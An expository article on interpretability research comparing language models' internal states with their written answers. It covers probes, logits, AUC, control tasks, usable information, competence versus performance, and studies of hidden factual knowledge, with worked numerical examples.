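# Internal representations of language models compared with their written behaviour

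## The two things being compared: internal states and written outputs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, one short piece at a time. It converts the input into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and transforms them through a series of layers. The vector for one piece of text after one layer is an internal state, which papers also call a hidden state, an activation or an intermediate representation. Users and most tests evaluate a model by its written output. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also examined the internal states of neural networks, and several groups have reported that a simple classifier can extract the right answer from a language model's states on questions where the model writes the wrong one. This is usually summarised as the model "knows more than it says". That phrase covers several claims, and evidence for one often doesn't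 support another.

### From a question to a token

A model given the question "Is 91 divisible by 7? Answer YES or NO." first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. (The correct answer is YES, because 91 = 7 × 13.) Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

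Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions, so that the last position in the question can receive what earlier layers computed at "91" and at "7". The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. Neither replaces the residual stream. Each computes something from it and adds the result, and whatever an early layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, L, the state at a position is therefore a sum:

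x(L) = x(0) + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs

Here x(0) is the vector the model first looked up. To get from the final state to a word, the model multiplies it by a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. These stored vectors are the columns of the unembedding matrix, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the score of a token w, its logit, as

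logit(w) = x(L) · u(w)

where u(w) is the column for w. (Many models rescale x(L) just before this step.) A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model takes the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

An invented model with only three numbers per state shows what can go wrong. Let the last state for the question about 91 be (3, 1, 2), the column for YES (2, 1, 1) and the column for NO (1, 1, 0). YES scores 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 and NO scores 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. The difference, 5, is the margin. Now ask about 92, which 7 does not divide, and let the last state be (1, 1, 2). YES scores 5, NO scores 2, and the margin is 3. The model writes YES both times, although the second margin is clearly smaller. Six more questions of the same kind might give this:

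| Number | Divisible by 7? | Margin, YES minus NO | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | yes | 5.0 | YES |
| 84 | yes | 4.6 | YES |
| 119 | yes | 4.1 | YES |
| 133 | yes | 3.4 | YES |
| 134 | no | 3.7 | YES |
| 92 | no | 3.0 | YES |
| 120 | no | 2.7 | YES |
| 85 | no | 2.2 | YES |

The written answers are right in four of the eight cases, the rate expected from random guessing. But a rule that writes YES only when the margin exceeds 3.2 gets seven of the eight right, with no change to the network. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports the same behaviour in a small model tested on 1,200 logic questions.

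### Where an answer can be read

Free text is the outermost place to look for a model's answer. The experimenter lets the model write and looks for an answer in the reply, which introduces failures unrelated to the question. In 113 of 1,200 free replies, the largest model that Villuri and colleagues tested wrote neither YES nor NO. Forced choice removes that problem by comparing only the logits of the two permitted answers and taking the larger. Under forced choice, the same model's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 94.3 percent.

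A forced choice between two answers yields a single bit. The margin, which is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, also measures the size of the preference. It equals the difference between their logits, so computing it requires no access to the inside of the model. Reading the last internal state, or the states at earlier layers and positions, requires access to the model itself.

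The model computes each of these readings from an earlier internal state, so information can be lost on the way to the text but not added. For example, a two-class model may pick the same class every time even though the right answer can be determined exactly from the other class's logit. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses this case to distinguish a wrong choice from lost information.

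In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost between internal states and output in three models that accept images. They showed each model a picture and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. They then trained classifiers to recover facts about the picture from the internal states and from the logits. From the internal states, the classifiers could recover nearly everything, including the colours and number of background objects that no question had mentioned. The logits of "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that could change the answer, such as whether noise had degraded the image. With more of the top logits, the classifiers could also recover the size and material of a sphere when the question had named only its colour. Many commercial services expose the top 20 logits.

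A model's output contains much more information as a list of logits than as a word, so a study that compares internal states with the written word alone may conclude that information is present only in the internal states when it is also in the logits.

Another method, the logit lens, reads earlier states without training a classifier. It multiplies an intermediate state by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to show which token the model would rank highest at that depth. The tuned lens refines this by first learning a correction for each layer.

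### Probes, AUC and held-out tests

The most common tool for studying internal states is the probe. Without changing the model, a researcher runs it on many questions with known answers, saves the state at a chosen layer and position, and fits a small classifier that predicts the answer from the state. Most probes are linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the state by a weight, add up the products and a constant, and output yes if the total is above zero. Probes are deliberately simple because a linear probe can hardly work out something like divisibility from raw digits, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the computation.

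The margin between the YES and NO logits is a linear score on the last state, with weights fixed by the unembedding matrix. Training a probe can find better weights, and the probe can also use an earlier layer. When a probe clearly outperforms the margin, the states separate true from false cases in a way that comparing YES with NO does not capture.

Researchers mostly compare such scores using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The table above has four positive and four negative cases, which make sixteen pairs. The divisible number has the higher margin in fifteen of them (the exception is 133 against 134), so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. The written answers are all the same, so every pair is a tie, and because ties count as half, their AUC is 0.5. AUC does not depend on where the cut-off between YES and NO lies,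 so researchers can use it to detect information that a badly placed cut-off would hide, but a model with a high AUC can still get many answers wrong.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples by memorising them. Researchers therefore score it on examples held out of training, and the choice of what to hold out matters a lot. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) scores every answer with a probe that was not trained on that answer's question. It also compares right and wrong answers to the same question, because across different questions a probe can do well just by recognising the hard ones. Villuri and colleagues used 30 forms of argument, each written out in 20 subject areas, and trained on 29 forms and tested on the thirtieth.

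Even when a probe does well on a strict held-out test, the model may not have learned what the probe is testing for. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) found that passing images of handwritten digits through an untrained network with random weights cut a probe's error from 8 to 2 percent. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews safeguards proposed since then, including Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives words random labels and checks how well the probe learns them. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its accuracy is due to its own learning rather than the model's.

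### Three claims in one phrase

"The model knows more than it says" can mean that the information is present in the model's internal states, that the model uses the information to produce its output, or that performance would improve if someone found a way to access it.

Probes can help show whether a model's internal states contain the information needed for a correct answer. Written behaviour alone cannot, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the information is missing or merely unexpressed. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) measured written answers and internal states separately on five yes-or-no tasks. When they blocked the flow of information from the instruction to everything after it, the share of correct written answers fell by 58 percentage points. Probe accuracy on the text being judged fell by only 0.8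 points, so the judgement remained about as readable from the internal states as before. The written score dropped far below what guessing would earn, presumably because the models mostly stopped writing "yes" or "no".

A probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds in its internal states. Researchers train the probe after the fact, and, as Belinkov stresses, nothing in the procedure ties what it finds to the model's own predictions. To test whether the model uses the information, they have to delete or replace it in the states and see how the output changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports such a test in very small, two-layer models trained on nested brackets. Probes could read how deep the nesting went, yet removing the directions they relied on had almost no effect on the output. Performance collapsed when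 the single attention link that carried the identity of the innermost open bracket was cut. Elazar and colleagues had already removed grammatical properties from a language model's states in 2021. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that how well a probe reads a property need not track how much the task depends on it.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing a model's internal states could improve its written answers. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a medical hazard. Its written replies identified 65 of the hazards (45 percent), while a probe on its internal states reached an AUC of 0.982. They then altered the internal states to try to improve detection. The best attempt on this model corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made it miss 4 of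 the 65 hazards it had previously identified.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems that the model has knowledge it mostly can't use. Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points, which they get by subtracting a detection rate from an AUC. A model that flagged every case as a hazard would have a detection rate of 100 percent, even though it couldn't tell hazards from harmless cases. The hazard and harmless cases also came largely from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would have an AUC of about 0.83, so some of what the probe detected and steering failed to bring out may have been the source of the case rather than medical knowledge.

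Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, is another way to test the same claim. If a little fine-tuning raises performance a lot, the model may already have had the ability. But fine-tuning can also teach the ability, so what the result shows depends on how much the model could have learned from the new examples. Sometimes a much smaller change is enough, as in the divisibility example, where setting a new cut-off at 3.2 shows that better answers were possible.

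None of these methods alone shows what kind of computation produced the answer. The word "symbolic" can cause confusion here because it can describe either behaviour or processing. Symbolic behaviour is what the model does in written tokens, with text as both input and output. Symbolic processing is computation by rules over variables that can stand for any content, such as "divide n by 7 and check for a remainder". A network could write correct answers about 91 and 84 from a memorised list of multiples, without containing such a rule. Tests on new cases can expose this, because the list would fail on numbers it lacks. Such tests cannot easily distinguish an explicit rule from another method that generalises just as well, such as one spread over patterns of many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns.

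### From competence and performance to hidden knowledge

The idea that behaviour can fall short of knowledge is much older than language models. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, the use of language in actual situations. Fluent speakers make false starts and lose track of long sentences, but linguists do not conclude from these errors that they don't know the grammar.

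Probing began separately, as a way of looking inside neural networks. Belinkov traces it to work in 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors. A year later, Alain and Bengio introduced linear "probes" as a general tool for inspecting every layer. In one of their image classifiers, the probes' error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block, even though later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones. They attribute this to the network turning information into a more convenient form. For example, the raw code of an image file may hold more information than the picture it displays, but a person who needs to escape a lion can recognize it in time only from the picture. A linear probe measures this kind of convenience, so the information may still be present at a layer where the probe fails.

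The two lines met when researchers began testing language models by asking them questions. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model has learned a rule of grammar. In the first, researchers give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. In the second, they quote the phrase and ask the model which word should come next. Across six models, comparing probabilities nearly always did at least as well as asking. Hu and Levy suggest that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, competence lies in the probabilities and performance in the reply to a prompt.

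The linguist Roni Katzir had already objected to any such division. He argued that people can recover from a slip when they have more time, whereas a model computes the same probabilities from the same text no matter how long one waits, so its failures are failures of competence. This is right for a fixed input but less convincing when the input can change, because a model with the same weights often does better with a few worked examples or room to write out intermediate steps.

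Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which does not depend on human-like knowledge. A competent model may still fail because the test requires an unrelated skill, because it has too little computation, or because another internal process interferes. The weak point of the definition is the phrase "ideal conditions", because almost any failure can be excused if evaluators choose the conditions after seeing the result, and almost any ability counts as competence if the conditions include enough further training.

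Researchers also disagree about what measures a model's competence. Hu and Levy use direct probabilities, whereas *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses internal states and doubts that even direct probabilities reveal competence fully. The probability margin can therefore count as competence under one definition and as an imperfect sign of it under the other, so the gap between "knowledge" and "behaviour" can grow or shrink with the definition alone.

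The stricter term "hidden knowledge" avoids part of this dispute. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal states captures the truth better than any score computed from its output probabilities. The table of multiples of 7 gives no evidence of hidden knowledge, because anyone with the invented model's output probabilities can calculate the margins.

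## What can be inferred in theory from a readable internal state

If a probe is more accurate than a model's written answers, that can't by itself support the conclusion that the model worked out the right answer and then failed to write it. The reasons are mostly mathematical.

### From the last state to the answer

Let Z be the correct answer to a question, R the last internal state, S the logits of the permitted answers and A the answer the model writes. The model computes S from R alone and, under forced choice, A from S alone. The conditional entropy H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z, in bits, that remains for someone who has seen R. For a yes-or-no question with both answers equally common, it is 1 if R is no help and 0 if R settles the matter. The data-processing inequality is the exact form of the rule that information can be lost on the way to the text but not added:

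H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | A)

Anyone who has the internal state can multiply it by the unembedding matrix to get the logits, then pick the largest logit to get the written answer.

For every model and every task, an ideal reader of the last state does at least as well as the written answer, because the answer is computed from that state. Real probes are not ideal, but they should often do better than the written answer because they use hundreds or thousands of numbers, while the answer supplies one bit.

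A win also leaves open where the loss happened. The state may hold something that the logits lack, which is the difference H(Z | S) − H(Z | R), or the logits may hold it and the final choice may discard it. Comparing a probe with the written answer lumps the two together. The two-class example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* separates them exactly. Its model has a state of just one number. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1 equally often, the state equals Z, and the logits of the answers 0 and 1 are (0, Z − 2):

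| Correct answer | State | Logit of 0 | Logit of 1 | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always writes 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the state gives the right answer on every error. The second logit also determines the right answer, so the probe's success does not show that the information is missing from the output probabilities. The model gives the answer 1 a probability of about 27 percent when 1 is correct and 12 percent when it is not, so a cut-off at 20 percent would make no mistakes. H(Z | R) and H(Z | S) are therefore both 0, while H(Z | A) is 1, because the whole bit is lost when the model picks the larger logit.

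A fairer test trains one decoder on the states and another on the logits, then compares them on the same new questions. If the logits keep all the relevant information in the states, the best possible decoders of each will do equally well. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on the late errors of a small model and detected no advantage for the state. An advantage would have been evidence that the logits had lost relevant information, though a poorly trained logit decoder can produce the same result.

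S contains only the logits of the permitted answers. The full list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, preserves far more information about the model's last state. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each state has 2,000 numbers, the model outputs 50,000 different weighted sums of those 2,000 numbers. Someone who knows the weights can ordinarily solve for the state, so the full output loses little information apart from rounding.

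### Information that a limited reader can use

The inferences in this section assume a reader with unlimited computing power, who could recover nearly everything about the input from the internal state of nearly any network. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely lead to different last states. The distance between those states is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in it. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different states, and training by gradient descent does not move the weights onto the thin set. Coarse rounding can break the guarantee, but billions of comparisons in six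 real models found no two prompts with the same last state.

The theorem also holds for untrained networks. The last state after "Is 91 divisible by 7?" identifies that prompt even if the weights are random, so a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the 91 and do the division itself. The presence of information in the state, in this sense, does not show that the model worked out the answer.

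A more useful notion has to limit the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by fixing a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear classifiers. Each predictor f takes in some evidence X and assigns a probability to every possible answer. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can reach, and usable information is the reduction that X brings:

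H_V(Z | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log f(Z given X)

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z | nothing) − H_V(Z | X)

"A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints" defines usable information as what a reader can extract with a given set of functions, V. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. The paper's main example is an encrypted message. In the ordinary sense, the message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation would break the code. For a reader who can't break it, the usable information is close to zero, and decryption raises it.

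Usable information can grow from one layer to the next, although total information cannot. Suppose a state contains two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and the correct answer is YES when they differ. A linear classifier that outputs probabilities can do no better on average than assign each answer 50 percent, so it has 0 usable bits. Now let a feed-forward layer add a third number to the state, max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a), which is 1 exactly when a and b differ. A linear classifier can read the answer from this number, so the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the total information stays at 1 bit throughout. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise describes such features as making existing information easier to use without creating any.

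How much usable information a state contains depends on the method used to read it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total information but low usable information if it encodes the label in a very nonlinear form. A linear probe would miss that label, but the model's later layers are nonlinear and might still use it. Villuri and colleagues accept this dependence and define what a model "knows" as what a linear reader can predict from its states.

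Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of what a state contains. This is right for total information, but the result of Nikolaou and colleagues makes that quantity nearly useless for comparing models, since a powerful enough probe would succeed even on random weights. Voita and Titov proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states, which at least accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

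### Three diagnoses for answers at chance

Suppose a model's written answers are no better than guessing. Villuri and colleagues separate three explanations using the AUC of the margin and the AUC of a probe:

| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Predicted remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a new cut-off, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Misalignment | near 0.5 | high | only methods with access to internal states |
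| Absence | low | equally low | none |

The invented model that answered YES to every question about multiples of 7 is miscalibrated, and moving its cut-off to 3.2 corrects most of its errors. A few worked examples in the prompt may do the same by lowering all the margins together.

The same model can illustrate misalignment. Its columns for YES and NO, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), differ by (1, 0, 1), so the margin is the first number of the state plus the third, and the second number has no effect on it. If the state recorded divisibility only in the second number, a probe would read it perfectly, but the margin would rank the cases at random, so no cut-off would help. The prediction that only internal access can help in this case seems too strong, because the second number still affects the logits of other tokens, and someone with the full list of logits might recover the answer from those.

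The absence of an answer from the internal state is the hardest of the three cases to establish. A linear probe can also fail because the answer is encoded nonlinearly, because it is at a position nobody examined, or because the probe had too few training examples. Even if the answer is absent, the prediction that nothing will help recover it applies only to rereading what the model computed in a single pass. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation, which may produce the missing answer.

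Real models can also fall between or outside these categories. The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested was mainly miscalibrated, but its probe did somewhat better than its margin. When they made a larger model answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the margin's AUC fell to 0.03 in one arrangement. That margin ranked the cases almost perfectly in the wrong order, which swapping the two letters would fix but no choice of cut-off could.

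### Whether the probe did the work

A high probe AUC supports either of the first two diagnoses only if the probe reads the answer from the state. It may instead have learned to work the answer out from whatever else the state contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built their control task to check for this, using ELMo, an early language model. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Grammar is useless for this, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

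| States | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Giving the probe a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised its accuracy by a tenth of a point on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones, so it used nearly all of its extra capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

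The untrained network in the last row had random weights but received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. Its accuracy on real tags came within 0.3 points of that of ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang prefer the reading suggested by the selectivity figures, that probes on the untrained network rely on the identity of the word, which is easy to pick out there, while probes on the second layer have to rely on something the model learned. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech from context.

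*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the assumption behind control tasks. Its prompt-based probing method scored 74.5 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other comparisons indicated the opposite. Each random tag depends only on the word it is assigned to, which the state may well preserve. A high control score can therefore reflect either a probe that memorises easily or a state from which the word is easy to read, and selectivity doesn't distinguish between them.

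Control tasks of this kind also can't distinguish between probes on strict held-out tests, because the tags are random and every probe scores at chance on words missing from the training data. Yet a probe can still compute the answer to the real task itself without memorising anything. For example, it can tell whether a number is divisible by 5 by checking whether the last digit is 0 or 5. A linear probe could learn this from any state in which the last digit is readable, and it would pass a test on new numbers. Running the same probe on an untrained network would expose the problem, because the digit is probably readable there too.

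The right control for a probe depends on which shortcut the data make possible. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes had a higher AUC than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

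Some shortcuts are in the text itself. If false statements in a test set contain "not" more often than true ones, a probe can use that word to tell them apart, and so can a classifier that has no access to the model. Villuri and colleagues therefore also scored their logic questions by word overlap between premises and conclusion. Overlap alone reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.96 for the probe, so only the difference can count as evidence about the model.

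### Readable but unused

Even a probe that passes all these checks may have found information that doesn't affect the model's answers. In the misalignment example, the second number of the last state could encode any fact in perfectly readable form without affecting the choice between YES and NO.

Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where a chosen linguistic property had the same value in every example, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states. One likely explanation is that a network passes along much of its input whether or not it needs it. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues makes it hard to see how a network could avoid this.

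Some evidence suggests that language models use the information that can be read from their internal states. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's states, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a property was to extract, the more the model's predictions tended to follow it. If a property can be read from a model's states, it seems fair to suspect that the model uses it.

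### Whether needing help counts against a capability

If the right answer is readable in a model's internal state and a small correction makes the model write it, did the model have the capability before the correction? Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old philosophical analysis of human abilities, on which a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. An antiques expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries keeps that ability in a dark room, even though they would fail there.

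To apply this to a language model, Harding and Sharadin define the model as the function from tokens to logits. The prompt and the method of choosing a token from the logits are background conditions, like the lighting in a room. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, its output is reliably correct whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task. Being directed at the task takes the place of trying, and does not imply that the model has intentions.

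The clause excludes lucky successes. A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asked for 23 + 34 gives the right answer without adding. Harding and Sharadin test for this by varying the input. The output should change when the numbers change, and stay the same when only the wording does. For yes-or-no questions, the new number must also change the correct answer. If the question is whether a number is divisible by 7, a perfect model would answer YES for both 91 and 84, so the test should replace 91 with a number like 92.

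On this account, the invented model that always writes YES may well be able to recognise multiples of 7. With the usual cut-off its answer never changes, so its output is not directed at the task and its errors are not evidence that it lacks the ability. The cut-off is one of the background conditions, and with a better one the model is nearly always right, though eight cases are too few to call that reliable. Harding and Sharadin also allow narrower claims about a model as deployed. With the cut-off fixed, a user who sees only the text has a system that can't do the task.

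Needing outside help does not by itself count against a capability, but some help does the task for the model. A cut-off of 3.2, chosen in advance and used for every question, cannot contain the answer to any particular one. At the other extreme, a powerful decoder attached to an untrained network could recover the question from the last state and do the division itself, and nobody would credit the network with the result. Most probes lie between these extremes. A reasonable way to place them is to give the same probe the raw text, or the states of an untrained network, and see how much of its success remains, since that part is not due to the trained model.

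Misaligned models are a harder case because their states may contain the right answer in a form that any linear reader can use, while no prompt or cut-off ever brings it out. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, a model trained so thoroughly against producing hate speech that no prompt could make it try. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can. They suggest that a model can do a task only if, in addition, something it is actually likely to do would lead to success. By that standard, a misaligned model is not able to give the answer even though it represents it.

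Changing the model to bring the answer out raises a further problem, because the changed model is strictly a different function from tokens to logits. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, and count its success as indirect evidence about the original only when the fine-tuning took very little computation. Steering also changes the function, at least during the run. Its success is better evidence that the model already had the ability if some prompt could have produced the same internal state.

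## Probes for factual knowledge and truth

Most claims that language models encode more knowledge than their answers show come from studies of factual questions. In a typical study, researchers ask a model who wrote a book or which company built a bus, train a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, and compare the probe with what the model writes. The probe usually performs better. How much this reveals about the model depends on which output score the probe is compared with and on whether the right and wrong answers differ in ways other than correctness.

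### Early truth probes

In 2022 Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's internal states that separates true statements from false ones, without giving the probe any labels. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe that assigns each text a probability p of being true. Training minimised this penalty:

[p(statement) − (1 − p(negation))]² + min(p(statement), p(negation))²

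The penalty's first term is zero when the probabilities assigned to a statement and its negation add up to 1. The second term pushes one of them towards 0, so the probe can't succeed by answering 0.5 every time. The resulting probes answered questions slightly more accurately than the models did when prompted. But the penalty isn't specific to truth, so a probe could satisfy both terms by detecting any property that a statement has and its negation lacks, such as being the opinion of a character in the prompt.

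Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labels instead. They collected true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, trained a small nonlinear classifier on five topics at a time, and tested it on the sixth. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got nearly the same figures. For Llama 2-7b, the classifier was right 83 percent of the time at the middle layer and 73 percent at the last. A language model prompted to judge the sentences was right 54 to 56 percent of the time. A classifier trained on the states of BERT, an older and smaller model, also reached only 54 percent, which suggests that the wording of the sentences did not reveal whether they were true.

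Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false sentences by putting a random wrong value into a true sentence, which produced "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34" and "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A language model would hardly ever write these sentences, so a probe could separate them from the true ones by how improbable they are. That would not help it detect a plausible falsehood.

The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that a model had written. Its AUC at the last layer was 0.77, and it classified 64 percent correctly with the usual cut-off of 0.5. Raising the cut-off to about 0.89 increased this to 73 percent, so a badly placed cut-off can reduce a probe's accuracy, as it can with written answers. The best layers were also at the end of the network instead of the middle.

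Servedio and colleagues then built harder test sets. For the first, they filled the same slot in each true sentence with every possible wrong value and computed each version's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. They favoured wrong values with low perplexity, and dropped a fact if the true version was not among the more plausible ones, assuming the model had not learned it. The second set used the model's own answers to quiz questions. The results only partly replicated earlier findings, and probes generalised poorly to model-generated text, where a detector of false statements would be most useful.

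Liu and colleagues (2023) studied disagreements between probes and models' written answers. In one example, a model answers yes to "Is Sting a police officer?" while the probe gives that answer a 10 percent chance of being correct. Across several models and datasets, however, most disagreements occurred where either the probe or the model's answer was uncertain. If a model gives yes a 52 percent probability and a probe gives no a 55 percent probability, a little noise in either could explain the disagreement, even if the model has not suppressed something it knows.

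### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the first careful definition of hidden knowledge and the most thorough test of it. They don't ask whether a model produces the right answer. They ask whether a score computed from the model puts right answers above wrong ones. For a single question,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

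K is close to an AUC computed separately for each question, except that a tie counts as zero instead of half. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows why separate scoring matters. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

Gekhman and colleagues compute K from three external scores, which use only output probabilities, and one internal score:

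- The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is the chance that the model would write exactly that answer.
- The length-adjusted probability takes the nth root of this product for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers do not lose merely by being long.
- P(True) comes from showing the model the question with a proposed answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability of the word "True".
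- The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's state after it has read the question and the answer.

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average K is higher for the internal score than for every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

Their worked example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" count as correct and the other four candidates as wrong, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs:

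| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

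By probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correctly ordered pairs, and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none. Adjusting for length removes the narrow lead "Volvo" had over "BMW Group". Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" does not count as correct. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

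The details make the perfect score less impressive. The probe gives its highest-ranked answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability below 0.5 of being correct, and one of the eight pairs depends on the difference between 0.080 and 0.065. A rule that ranks answers higher when they share a word with the question would also score 8/8, because both correct answers contain "Volvo" and no wrong one does. Nothing indicates that the probe used this rule, but the example can't exclude that possibility.

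### A thousand answers to each question

The full study covers about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. For every question, they took the model's most probable answer and drew 1,000 more at random. If the answer in the reference database was not among them, they added it. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and its accuracy was above 99 percent when checked against human labels.

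A probe can learn facts during its own training, so the training and test questions had no people, products or companies in common. Facts learned from the training questions would therefore not help the probe on the test. The training set contained only questions the model had answered correctly, each with one right and one wrong answer, to make the probe learn to distinguish between answers to the same question rather than between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

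The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every relation in every model. The gaps below are relative to the best external score, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 percent:

| Model | Random answers per question | Average relative gap in K |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 200 | 12.5% |

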